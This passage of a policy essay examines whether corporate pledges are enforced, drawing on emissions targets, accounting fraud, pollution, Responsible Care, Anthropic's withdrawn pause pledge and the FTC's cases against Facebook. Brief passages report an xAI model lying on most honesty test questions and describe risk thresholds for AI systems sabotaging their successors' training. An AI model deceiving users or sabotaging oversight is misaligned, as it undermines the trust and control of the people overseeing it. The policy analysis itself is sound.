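To see whether investors cared, the researchers measured share returns over three days around each time the news could have reached them: CDP's release of its data on 11 October 2021, the company's own sustainability report, and any press coverage. They subtracted the return expected from the movement of the whole market. They also checked whether companies that missed their targets then got worse press, lower environmental ratings or more shareholder proposals about the environment than those that met them.

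They found no statistically significant penalty on any of these measures. They tested whether investors had already reacted to earlier reports of slow progress, whether investors forgave companies whose targets were ambitious or whose business the pandemic had disrupted, and whether emissions don't matter much in some industries. None of these explanations accounted for the result. The one exception was that MSCI, a ratings firm, gave lower environmental scores to companies that had missed unambitious targets.

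This result rules out a large penalty but not a modest one. If a typical company's shares move by 3% over three days for unrelated reasons, an average across 88 companies would be uncertain by about 0.6 percentage points either way, or $600 million for a company worth $100 billion.

Investors and journalists also can't punish a failure they don't know about. The researchers found headlines about the failure for only three of the 88 companies that missed their targets, though their search would have overlooked articles that mentioned it only in the body. If the chance of discovery were three in 88, the $9 billion limit in the earlier example of future trust would fall to about $300 million.

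Journalists reported on only three of the 88 companies that missed their targets, and all three were among the 16 that had disclosed the miss in their sustainability reports. Companies that admitted missing a target therefore had roughly a one-in-five chance of bad press. None of the other 392 companies that missed or dropped a target received any.

The headline mentioned the missed target for two of the three companies, Kraft Heinz and FedEx. Relative to the market, Kraft Heinz's shares fell 5.8% and FedEx's fell 4.2% over the twelve days around the article. Both companies received environmental shareholder proposals the following year. Other news could easily have moved the shares over twelve days. But if publicity caused the falls, investors punished the companies that had been honest, much as xAI was criticized for a dishonesty score it had published itself.

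### Rewards for announcing a target

Earlier, when the companies announced their targets, share prices didn't react significantly either, but media sentiment and the companies' environmental scores from two ratings firms improved. At least 89 companies got press coverage for announcing a target, compared with 51 for the outcome, good or bad.

Journalists and raters seem to have believed the companies and then not checked whether they met their targets. They would have had no reason to reward the targets if they had thought they were empty promises. Companies were rewarded when they announced the targets and nobody withdrew the reward afterwards, which Jiang and colleagues describe as an opportunity for a "free lunch".

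Such a reward ought to attract insincere companies. Companies that set their first targets later tended to have worse environmental records, and the researchers suggest that some had noticed the lack of accountability and never intended to meet their targets. A simpler explanation is that the companies with the best environmental records set targets first.

Requiring companies to disclose more may not solve the problem by itself. In countries with mandatory environmental disclosure, roughly a third of the companies dropped their targets silently, compared with about a fifth elsewhere. Companies under more pressure may find it safer to drop a target than to report missing it, or companies elsewhere may report success less accurately. Either way, a disclosure rule would need to cover what happened to old targets as well as current targets.

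### False accounts and polluted rivers

Investors do punish some kinds of corporate misconduct severely. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) studied all 585 cases from 1978 to 2002 in which US authorities took action against a company for misreporting its finances. They added up the fall in each company's share value on the days when news of the misconduct or the case came out, then worked out how much of the fall had causes other than lost trust.

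One such cause is that false accounts inflate the share price. In one example, a company has $100 of assets, and investors value it at 1.5 times that amount, or $150. The managers report $110 of assets, so the price rises to $165. When the truth comes out, the price should fall by $15 even if everyone still trusts the company. Suppose it falls by $55, to $110, and investors expect $5 in fines and settlements. The remaining $35 is the reputational loss, which is the extra costs and lost sales that investors expect because customers, suppliers and lenders will offer the company worse terms.

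Among the 384 companies with enough data, the average fall was 38%, and the falls totalled $152.5 billion. Fines and settlements made up about 9% of that total, and the correction of inflated prices about 25%. The remaining two-thirds was reputational loss, about seven and a half times the fines and settlements.

This method attributes to reputation every loss the researchers couldn't otherwise explain, including the time managers spend on the investigation. Some of these companies were also failing, and investors may have learned that when they learned of the fraud. The researchers therefore repeated the calculation for the 194 companies that survived the whole process, and the reputational share was even higher, at 73%. Even if the estimate is well off, the reputational penalty could still be larger than the legal one.

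Pollution had a very different result. In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) compared the fall in a company's share value after a violation with its fines, damages and clean-up costs. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, they collected 478 violations from 1980 to 2000, with documented fines for 148, and measured returns over two days around the first press report. Share prices fell significantly, but the legal penalties explained about all of the fall, leaving little or nothing to attribute to lost trust.

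Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis and confirmed its result. They again found no significant reputational penalty on average when they applied the method to more recent violations, so greater public concern about the environment doesn't seem to have changed the pattern.

This is probably because a company's reputation, as these researchers measure it, depends on the people who trade with it. A lender who learns that a paint manufacturer has falsified its accounts will worry about being repaid and charge more interest. If the same manufacturer has poured solvent into a river, its paint is as good as before and, apart from the fine, the lender's money is as safe. The people downstream suffer and may never trust the company again, but they did little business with it in the first place. The accounting cases also support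 this explanation, because reputational losses were larger at companies that depended more on implicit contracts, the understandings that trading partners rely on without an enforceable written term.

Missing an emissions target resembles both kinds of misconduct. The company has failed to do what it said, which might make a lender doubt its other statements, but the people harmed are mostly strangers. Investors reacted as they had to pollution. They do respond to missed earnings targets, which earlier research cited by Jiang and her colleagues links to falling share prices, smaller bonuses for chief executives and bad press. These comparisons are all consistent with investors reacting less when strangers are harmed, but they don't isolate that effect, because the cases differ in other ways. A missed earnings target is direct evidence to shareholders that their shares are worth less, and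 falsifying accounts is a lie, whereas a company can miss an emissions target despite its best efforts.

### An industry that pledged together

Companies in the same industry may also share a reputation, which gives careful companies a reason to restrain careless ones. The American chemical industry tried this after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and polls showed most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. In 1989 the industry's trade association created the Responsible Care programme and required all of its roughly 180 members to join.

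The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but members set their own targets for reducing pollution and assessed their own progress each year. Nobody outside a company had to verify its report. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reported that it had never done so.

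King and Lenox used the US government's records of toxic releases from 3,606 chemical plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size making similar products. Members were dirtier than non-members to begin with and improved no faster afterwards. In the simplest analysis they improved more slowly, but that difference was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for lasting differences between companies, so the study doesn't show that the programme made its members worse. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

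The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, and emissions fell faster after Responsible Care began. That acceleration came from companies outside the programme. Members' emissions also fell, but no faster than before, so their decline alone is not good evidence that the programme worked.

Membership may even have protected some of the worst polluters. King and Lenox suggest that a shared code can act as a "smoke screen" because it makes careful and careless companies look alike and gives a company something to cite after an accident. The White House commitments could have a similar effect, since OpenAI and Apple signed the same list despite very different records.

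The two researchers contrast the chemical industry with American nuclear power, whose own safety institute had a much better reputation for changing companies' behaviour. That institute could pass its findings to the federal regulator, which in one case shut a plant down. The nuclear industry was also smaller, and regulation left its companies with less reason to compete, so the threat of a shutdown may not be the only reason for the difference. Antitrust law also limits the penalties that a trade association can impose by itself. The chemical industry later moved some way towards outside checks. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes the industry's reply to the research, which said it had replaced the old codes and introduced a mandatory security programme with third-party verification.

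### Who would punish an AI company

Much of the catastrophic risk from AI falls on people with no ties to its developers, such as the victims of a biological weapon built with an untested model. Judging by pollution and emissions targets, a developer that skipped a test would face little market penalty before any harm occurred, especially if nobody outside the company knew.

However, even a small percentage loss can strongly deter a very large company. The emissions study might well have missed a fall of 0.6%, but a company worth $1 trillion would lose $6 billion from it. In the earlier option model, that loss would be enough to make the company run a $1 billion test, but not a $10 billion one.

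Some of an AI company's trading partners also have more at stake than a paint manufacturer's lender. A bank that uses a model to handle customers' accounts would suffer directly if the model leaked their details or misreported what it had done. The bank can't inspect the model properly, so it relies on the developer's word. The accounting cases suggest that reputational losses are largest where a company depends on that sort of trust. But the bank has no more to fear than anyone else from a model that helps make a weapon. A broken pledge about weapons might lead it to doubt the developer's other promises, but customers and investors don't seem to have doubted polluters in that way. Business customers will therefore probably enforce pledges on security and reliability better than pledges on catastrophic risk.

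Researchers may be different, because many of them care about the strangers. They are scarce, rivals will hire them at once, and they are more likely than a journalist to notice when a company skips a test. Jiang and her colleagues didn't measure whether missed targets made it harder to hire or keep staff, so their result is little evidence about this kind of penalty. Leike's resignation from OpenAI was one such penalty, but it wasn't large enough to change the company's mind. Reactions to Anthropic's 2026 withdrawal of its pause pledge offer another test.

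Officials can punish a company on behalf of people it never dealt with. Legal penalties accounted for most of the share value that polluters lost. An AI developer therefore probably risks more by breaking a pledge to a government that could still regulate it than by breaking the same pledge to the public.

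## Anthropic's pledge to pause, from 2023 to its withdrawal in 2026

Anthropic's pledge to pause drew more attention than corporate climate targets, which companies dropped with hardly anyone noticing. Rivals modelled their own frameworks on the pledge, and critics argued with Anthropic's staff about its wording for more than two years. When Anthropic withdrew it in February 2026, people on both sides wrote at length about what they thought it had meant.

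### The text of 2023

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy assigned higher AI Safety Levels (ASLs) to models that might be more dangerous, and each level required its own safeguards. Anthropic's models were then at ASL-2. ASL-3 covered, among other things, a model that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards for those models weren't ready.

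Anthropic stated the commitment more bluntly in later versions of the policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) calls the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable. Someone who read only the first page would have taken this as a promise.

But from the beginning, Anthropic had reserved the right to amend the policy. Under the procedure in force in 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, proposed changes. The board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to hold itself accountable, but the public had no say in the decision.

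The first version also had an escape clause, which Williams and Freund quote in a footnote to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if "a clearly bad actor" was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help to stop it. Ordinary competition fell far short of this, so the pledge would still have bound Anthropic if a rival had taken its customers by releasing a better model with weaker safeguards.

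METR, which developed the idea of such policies with Holden Karnofsky, suggested a broader clause around the same time. Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) describes a clause that would have let a developer continue if its rivals' scaling was unacceptably dangerous and it had exhausted other ways of preventing the danger. The developer would then have had to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. So people working on these policies were already thinking about careless rivals in 2023, but Anthropic's first policy made very little allowance for such rivals.

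### Wider exits

Version 2.0, in October 2024, kept the commitment to pause but widened the escape clause. The clause now applied if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was "on track to imminently pass" one, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, since its models would add little to the risk. The company would also admit how large the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate.

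OpenAI added a similar clause to its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. The clause lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also says it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

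OpenAI's clause depends on a rival's release, which everyone can see, whereas Anthropic's could depend on a forecast about a rival's unreleased model. In both cases the company itself decides whether the rival's safeguards are good enough. If one company lowers its safeguards because of a careless competitor, the next can cite that as a reason to lower its own. OpenAI's commitment to stay more protective than the rival should slow such a decline, provided OpenAI can tell how protective the rival is.

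With version 2.0, Anthropic also reported four ways it had fallen short of the first version. For instance, it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. It judged that none of this had made its models appreciably less safe. It promised to track compliance better and extended the deadline to six months. Admitting small breaches without being asked is good evidence that a company takes its rules seriously. A company that takes its rules seriously might still relax one afterwards, but doing so also shows how easily Anthropic could change its own rules.

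### The promise to define the next level

In 2023 Anthropic promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", so that it would never approach a new level of danger without knowing what the next one required. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. The journalist Garrison Lovely thought the promise had lapsed, and reported in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) that Anthropic's policy at the time had no public definition of ASL-4.

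An Anthropic spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 text was "outdated" and referred him to the October 2024 revision. After he published, Anthropic added that the policy did define the capabilities that would call for ASL-4. Lovely replied that the original promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that show when a model is getting close to those capabilities, and that the policy didn't set these out in the promised detail. Anthropic could also argue that it hadn't yet reached ASL-3, because it had applied the ASL-3 protections as a precaution, without concluding that the model needed them.

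The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives a different date from the spokesperson's. According to the changelog, Anthropic decided "not to maintain" the commitment in version 2.1, on 31 March 2025, less than two months before the release, because dangerous capabilities don't fall into neat levels. The summary of version 2.1 on Anthropic's web page about the policy's history mentions a new commitment to reconsider all the thresholds from time to time but leaves out the promise it replaced, which readers could find only by opening a marked-up copy of the policy.

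Anthropic had therefore changed the text before it had to fulfil the old promise. If the policy was revisable, this was probably not a breach, but Anthropic gave poor notice of the change. Lovely asked what a commitment means if a company can withdraw it without public scrutiny. The spokesperson objected that Anthropic couldn't simply update the policy "at any time", because it had a defined process and followed it rigorously. That process protects against a hasty decision by one executive, but it doesn't protect outsiders when the whole company finds a change convenient.

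Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May, eight days before the release. ASL-3 requires Anthropic to protect its model weights from theft, and the new version no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that the danger came mostly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that the few employees able to steal one made little difference. That may be right, but Karnofsky later wrote that some people had believed the standard covered even skilled employees with authorized access, and that protecting against them would have been unrealistic in the time available. Anthropic had removed the doubt about whether it met the standard by narrowing the standard.

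### What version 3.0 kept and gave up

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Version 3.0 separates the company's own plans, which it expects to carry out regardless of what its rivals do, from recommendations for the industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| A model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
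| A model helps expert teams to make new weapons far worse than past catastrophes | Extend protections of that strength to more uses, and share the worst threats with policymakers | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with much tighter security |
| AI systems are trusted and capable enough to sabotage, for example, the training of their successors | Describe the systems, the monitoring and the risk in public reports | A strong argument that the systems won't do this |
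| AI can do, or dramatically speed up, the work of large research teams | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development, tests of the models' behaviour, and outside review | A strong argument covering state-backed users, malicious insiders and the models' own goals |

Anthropic gave up its duty to build stronger safeguards before going further, though it didn't lower any it already had. For example, the tighter security in the second row would be roughly RAND's Security Level 4, which Williams and Freund describe as protection against theft by states. The old policy required something similar at the next level of danger, but the new one only recommends it. Williams and Freund add that it's unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to carry out its own plans.

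A smaller pause pledge remains in an appendix and applies only to "highly capable" models. The working test is whether a model could compress two years of AI progress into one, measured at the 2018 to 2024 pace. If Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs.

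These clauses reverse the default for uncertain cases. The old policy required Anthropic to pause unless a rival's conduct excused it, while the new one lets it continue unless it has good evidence about all its rivals. If Anthropic and two rivals are within a few months of each other and one rival is careless, Anthropic isn't clearly ahead and can't say that all its competitors are safe. Neither clause then requires it to pause, although a pledge to pause would matter most in a close race like this.

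Anthropic offers more openness in exchange. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists its goals for security, alignment (making models pursue the aims their makers intend), safeguards and policy. These are "not hard commitments but rather public goals", and Anthropic will publicly grade itself on them. Every three to six months, it will publish a Risk Report on the models it has released and on internal models that pose significant extra risks. In each report, Anthropic must explain why the benefits justify the risks. If it goes ahead partly because its rivals are dangerous anyway, it must say how it compares with them and what it has done to get governments to act. When that argument plays a major role, the board and the Trust must approve the report.

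Outside checks on these reports are limited. Anthropic must get an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. It says it aims to get such reviews earlier, but no well-established organizations exist to do them. About once a year, a third party will check whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were good. Williams and Freund think the company could easily have promised more, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval for the most capable models.

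Anthropic amended the policy four more times by July 2026. In version 3.1, it made explicit that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Version 3.2 strengthened the policy by letting the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.4, effective 8 July and the latest on Anthropic's list, requires the company to show unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees. In version 3.0, Anthropic had promised to show them to all staff with ordinary clearance, and had relied on those readers to object if it removed too much from the public version. Two hundred readers may be enough for that check, but Anthropic now has more say in who they are.

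Anthropic has kept to the timetable so far. Its second Risk Report appeared on 14 August, a little under six months after version 3.0. In April it announced that it had met two Roadmap goals by launching some ambitious security projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. These are early and fairly undemanding tests, since launching a project is much easier than completing it.

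### The argument for withdrawing the pledge

Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on version 3.0, so he has a stake in defending it. He writes that the policy always allowed revision, but he concedes that readers could easily conclude that Anthropic had bound itself to pause alone, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". He thinks nobody should ever have aimed for such a pledge. He had wanted these policies to push companies to build safeguards, give governments practices they could later require, and spread agreement about the risks.

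Karnofsky also argued that the pledge discouraged honest assessments inside the company. Once its models crossed the next danger thresholds, Anthropic would have had to protect them from state-backed thieves. Its leaders saw a reasonable probability of that happening within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build the protection in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down just as much. Staff who found that a model had crossed a threshold would be stopping their own company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models fell short of the thresholds or that safeguards were on track, though he doesn't think his colleagues made unreasonable calls.

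An announcement two weeks before version 3.0 gives this some support. On 10 February, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a lower threshold, for automating the work of a junior AI researcher. It admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it liked. Crossing that threshold would have required only a written argument about the risks. If the company's future had depended on a judgement this uncertain, anyone would have found it hard to make impartially.

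But any rule with consequences gives people a reason to deny that it applies. Taxpayers have a reason to understate their income, and governments respond with audits instead of abolishing income tax. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and let an outside body decide whether it applied to a model. Karnofsky would presumably answer that no such body was ready and that the pause would still have been a mistake. The new policy hasn't removed the incentive, because Anthropic itself decides whether a model is "highly capable", and that finding may require it to delay or obtain an outside review. It has already reworded the threshold twice, once to make it clearer and once to track the danger better. Those may well be the real reasons, but outsiders can't easily check.

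Karnofsky also thinks that pausing alone could backfire. There may be a long period in which a company can't show that its models are safe or that they are dangerous. Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. Nine months later, after a randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects that if Anthropic paused during such a period, policymakers would think it was raising a false alarm, and some competitors would be delighted. He can imagine circumstances in which Anthropic should pause alone, but doesn't think anyone can specify them in advance.

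Williams and Freund are less sure. They write that a pause would have been a credible signal and might have spurred others to act, whereas a report in which a company calls the risk unacceptable but defends the release won't have the same effect. No frontier developer is known to have paused alone under such a pledge before February 2026, so both views are guesses. Karnofsky's seems more likely to be right while evidence of danger is weak. It seems less likely to hold if a company could show officials a frightening test result, a case the old pledge would also have covered.

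The two researchers work at GovAI, an AI policy research organization, and they disliked version 3.0 at first. They changed their minds partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. As they see it, the company could have kept the pledge and honoured it, kept it and later used the escape clause, or dropped it openly. They prefer the last option to a pledge that Anthropic wouldn't follow. They dislike the escape clause because it would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its own models added little risk. Version 3.0 allows that argument too, though the board and the Trust have to approve it.

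Their reasoning depends on the prediction that Anthropic would have broken the pledge. If there was even a one-in-five chance that it would have paused at a dangerous moment, dropping the pledge gave up something valuable. Williams and Freund also fear that other companies will cite the change as a reason to weaken their own pledges without publishing more in return. They argue that if Anthropic believes only collective action can keep the risk low, it should campaign harder for regulation.

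### What staff told people

Oliver Habryka runs LessWrong, the forum where Karnofsky published his defence. In a reply, Habryka wrote that Anthropic employees had told him "on more than a dozen occasions" that the policy bound the company. He had been asking them about an earlier understanding, which he thought Anthropic had broken, that it wouldn't push forward the state of AI. They answered that any such understanding had been vague, but that the scaling policy was an explicit commitment he should hold Anthropic to.

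Some also told Habryka that Anthropic was ready to pause if it couldn't protect its models from state-backed hackers. He thought that level of security was out of reach and correctly predicted that Anthropic would change the standard before it had to meet it. Almost every employee he spoke to dismissed this, and many told him to defer to people with more experience in security.

Habryka also quotes a public exchange with Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic. Someone had complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, and Hubinger had insisted that it did. After version 3.0 came out, Hubinger said he had only been describing what the text required, and had never claimed that the text couldn't change. Habryka compares this to a website operator that assures a worried user it has committed never to share private messages, then changes its privacy policy a week later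 and shares them.

Hubinger's defence is literally correct, but people who ask when a company would pause want to know what it will do. A reply that omits the company's power to rewrite the rule is likely to mislead them. Habryka adds that he and Hubinger had also set up a prediction market, where people bet on future events, and that it had no exception for amendments. This suggests both men were thinking about what Anthropic would do, not only about a document's wording.

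It's harder to establish who relied on these assurances. Habryka recalls people who argued that America had to build powerful AI before China did. When he objected that China would steal the models, they cited Anthropic's commitment as evidence that good security was possible. Another critic wrote that people had made career decisions because of the pledge. Karnofsky accepted that there was probably some truth in such claims, but was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who had promised what and who had acted on it.

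He has a point. Nobody in these exchanges described a case as definite as Priya's, with a named promise, a resignation and a sum of money. Habryka himself expected Anthropic to change the standard, much as residents in Ypsilanti doubted General Motors. His account is therefore good evidence of what employees said, but not evidence that he relied on it or that every employee said the same. He describes Karnofsky's statements over the years as clear and consistent. The company seems to have let some of its staff describe the standard as a promise and others describe it as a plan, and it benefited from both.

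### What kind of pledge it was

The record best fits the view that the pledge was a revisable policy, though with an important reservation. Anthropic followed its existing amendment procedure and announced the change, with reasons, before it had to choose between pausing and breaking the pledge. As far as outsiders can tell, it never trained or released a model that the version of the policy then in force prohibited.

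Anthropic may not have fully described its intentions in 2025. Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025. In Version 2.2, released three months later, Anthropic still called the policy a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Karnofsky was only one adviser, and he describes a long and effortful process, so the board may have fully intended to keep the commitment until it changed its mind. But by 2025 at least some people at Anthropic knew that the pledge might not last. The company could have said that it was reconsidering, which would have given supporters up to a year's warning.

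Early notice is also weaker evidence for the policy reading than it looks, because a company that saw its pledge as an option might give it too. Suppose such a company sees an even chance that its pledge will require a pause costing $20 billion. If so, it would break the pledge instead, at a cost of $4 billion in lost trust. Waiting therefore has an expected cost of $2 billion. Withdrawing the pledge now, with a thoughtful explanation, would cost $1 billion, so the company withdraws now. Karnofsky reasons in a similar way when he writes that a change at the last possible moment would send a much worse signal, though his concern is the example set for other developers, not Anthropic's profits.

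His account of the original aims also sounds a little like the option reading. He says the pledges didn't need to be ironclad because companies would work hard to avoid the embarrassment of falling short. This treats embarrassment as the consequence a company accepts if it chooses not to keep its pledge. But nothing in the published text told readers that the company had this choice, so his account can explain how the pledge was supposed to work but not what it meant.

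The first page of the policy and the employees' assurances support reading the pledge as a promise. The right to amend counts against that reading, at least on Shiffrin's strict view of promising, but a right to amend needn't include a right to abandon the central undertaking. A tenant whose landlord may "update the house rules" expects changes to the laundry room's hours, not a rule that lets the landlord sell the tenant's furniture. In version 2.0, Anthropic said it was keeping the commitment to pause even as it loosened other things, so readers had some reason to think the commitment was fixed. The pledge came close to being a promise to the people whom staff told to hold Anthropic to its thresholds, and those people have a fair complaint.

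On the conditional reading, the pledge always depended on what rivals did. Williams and Freund think this was true in principle, because of the escape clause. But the 2023 clause required an emergency caused by a reckless actor, and even the wider 2024 clause required a rival to have passed a threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic didn't claim in February 2026 that either condition had been met. It wrote that the situation it feared, with one developer pausing while others raced ahead, "has not yet arisen". Instead, it used its power to amend the policy, for a reason that the original clause had deliberately allowed only in narrow circumstances. Version 3.0 is much closer to a true conditional pledge than earlier versions were.

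The pledge did change Anthropic's behavior, and the company spent money to follow it. Karnofsky credits the policy with much of Anthropic's work on filters that stop its models from helping to make biological and chemical weapons. Research, product and sales staff all had to cooperate, and customers complained about false alarms. He doubts Anthropic would have done the work without the policy. Habryka questions how much the work achieved, because he believes a determined person can get around any model's protections in about ten hours.

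Karnofsky's examples also show how a binding pledge can misdirect effort. To meet the ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic concentrated on a few measures, such as limiting how much data can leave its network, which makes it harder to steal a large model. He worries that it neglected many dull improvements that would have made the company safer overall. This is a good reason to revise a list of safeguards, but a weaker reason to withdraw the pledge to wait until the safeguards are adequate.

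### What the withdrawal cost

Customers evidently didn't leave Anthropic in large numbers after version 3.0. The company reported run-rate revenue (its latest revenue scaled up to a full year) of $14 billion on 12 February 2026 and more than $30 billion on 6 April, six weeks after version 3.0 was released.

That doesn't show the withdrawal cost Anthropic nothing, because nobody knows what its revenue would have been if it had kept the pledge. If revenue would have reached $31 billion instead of $30 billion, the withdrawal cost the company $1 billion a year. Companies were buying AI tools very quickly that spring, and such growth in demand can hide a modest loss of trust. Anthropic was also in a public confrontation with the Department of War around then, which won it some admirers and may have made up for any customers it lost over the pledge.

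Customers are also as unlikely as a polluter's lenders to impose the penalty. Some may even have welcomed the change, since it is awkward to depend on a supplier that might stop developing its product for years.

The damage is easier to see among people who followed the policy closely. Habryka wrote that Anthropic had failed so often to set reasonable expectations that an adversarial relationship with it was becoming very hard to avoid, though he thought Karnofsky's frankness helped. Williams and Freund report that some people have lost trust in Anthropic's commitments and may now doubt the new ones. Other critics had no trust to lose because they had never believed the pledge. These accounts don't show how many researchers left or turned down a job, and revenue figures wouldn't reflect such losses for a long time.

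Withdrawing the pledge may hurt Anthropic more later, when it needs rivals to believe it. Anthropic says in its new policy that it will match careful competitors and delay if they are all safe. A competitor considering whether to slow down has to decide whether Anthropic would wait too, and it has now seen the company withdraw one pledge to pause before it required a pause. But Anthropic announced the withdrawal openly instead of pretending that its models weren't dangerous, so the competitor might reasonably trust its next announcement a little more.

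## Facebook's privacy promises and the legal risk in safety statements

Anthropic announced that it was dropping its pause pledge, so people who followed the news had little reason to keep relying on it. A company takes a greater legal risk if it stops doing what it says but leaves the statement in place, because consumer law covers misleading statements, even voluntary ones. No law required Facebook to tell its users that they could control who saw their information, but in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion after the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, accused it of misleading them a second time.

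### What counts as deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The FTC explained in a policy statement of 1983 what it has to show to prove deception:

- The company made a statement, left something out or followed a practice that was likely to mislead.
- It would mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. If the company was addressing a particular group, such as teenagers, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.
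- The point was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what people bought or did. The FTC presumes that express claims are material.

The FTC doesn't have to find anyone who was misled. It also doesn't have to prove consideration or a particular person's reliance on the statement, which are the main obstacles to enforcing a safety pledge as a contract or through promissory estoppel. But private citizens can't sue under Section 5, so if the FTC doesn't act, they have to use a state consumer law.

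xAI's limit on dishonesty shows how these elements might apply to a safety framework. A reader of the framework in August 2025 would have expected any model that xAI released to lie on fewer than half of the test questions, and Grok Code Fast 1 lied on 71.9%. Honesty plausibly matters to people choosing a model, probably more than the results of tests for biological weapons do. xAI could answer that it published the score, that the framework said its thresholds were ones it "may utilize", and that hardly any customers read such documents. The FTC might still win, since a disclosure in one document doesn't always cure a misleading statement in another, but it would be a novel case.

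### What Facebook told its users

In November 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of deceiving its users. Facebook had told them that an outside app would receive only the information it needed to work. According to the FTC, a television quiz app could often obtain a user's relationship status and the web address of every photo the user had uploaded. The FTC said Facebook had also falsely claimed that it didn't share personal information with advertisers and that nobody could access the photos in a deleted account.

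Facebook's Verified Apps programme was the closest parallel to an AI company's claims about testing. Facebook charged app developers up to $375 for a badge showing users that it had checked an app's security. The FTC alleged that Facebook had done no more to check these apps than any others. An AI company that advertises outside testing but never arranges it would be making much the same kind of claim.

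The FTC also objected to the way Facebook had changed its policy. In December 2009 Facebook made public some information that users had been able to restrict, such as their lists of friends. The FTC called this deceptive because Facebook hadn't properly explained the change, and unfair because Facebook had applied new rules, without asking users, to information they had handed over under the old ones.

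So even a company whose statements are openly revisable can break the law by revising them, if people have already given it something because of the old version. This problem mostly doesn't arise with safety frameworks, because when a developer weakens the tests for its next model, customers can cancel their subscriptions, and the company usually isn't holding anything they gave it in return for the old tests.

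Facebook settled without admitting the allegations, and the FTC finalised the binding consent order in August 2012. Facebook paid no penalty. For 20 years, it could not misrepresent its privacy practices and had to get users' express consent before overriding their settings, run a privacy programme and undergo an independent assessment every two years.

### Five billion dollars

According to the FTC, Facebook removed a notice from its main privacy page four months after the order became final. The notice had warned users that information they shared with friends could also reach the apps those friends used, and this sharing continued after the notice was gone. In March 2018 journalists reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of users through a personality quiz that far fewer people had taken.

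The FTC concluded that Facebook had repeatedly broken the 2012 order. In July 2019 it announced a settlement requiring Facebook to pay $5 billion, set up a privacy committee on its board and have its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, certify compliance every quarter. A federal judge approved the settlement in April 2020. Two of the five commissioners had voted against it, and one, Rohit Chopra, objected that it did little to change the advertising business that had given Facebook a reason to break the order.

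The penalty was about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue of $55.8 billion and about 23% of its profit that year. It was 3% of Facebook's total revenue from 2012 to 2018, which was about $167 billion.

Facebook's shares rose 1.8% on 12 July 2019, when the press reported that the FTC had approved a settlement of about $5 billion. This added roughly $10 billion to the company's value. The shares rose about 1% on the day of the official announcement. These rises don't show that the penalty cost nothing, because Facebook had told investors in April to expect a loss of $3 billion to $5 billion, and they were probably relieved that it was no worse. Even if the penalty had been a complete surprise, its effect on the share price would have been hard to see, because $5 billion was less than 1% of the company's value.

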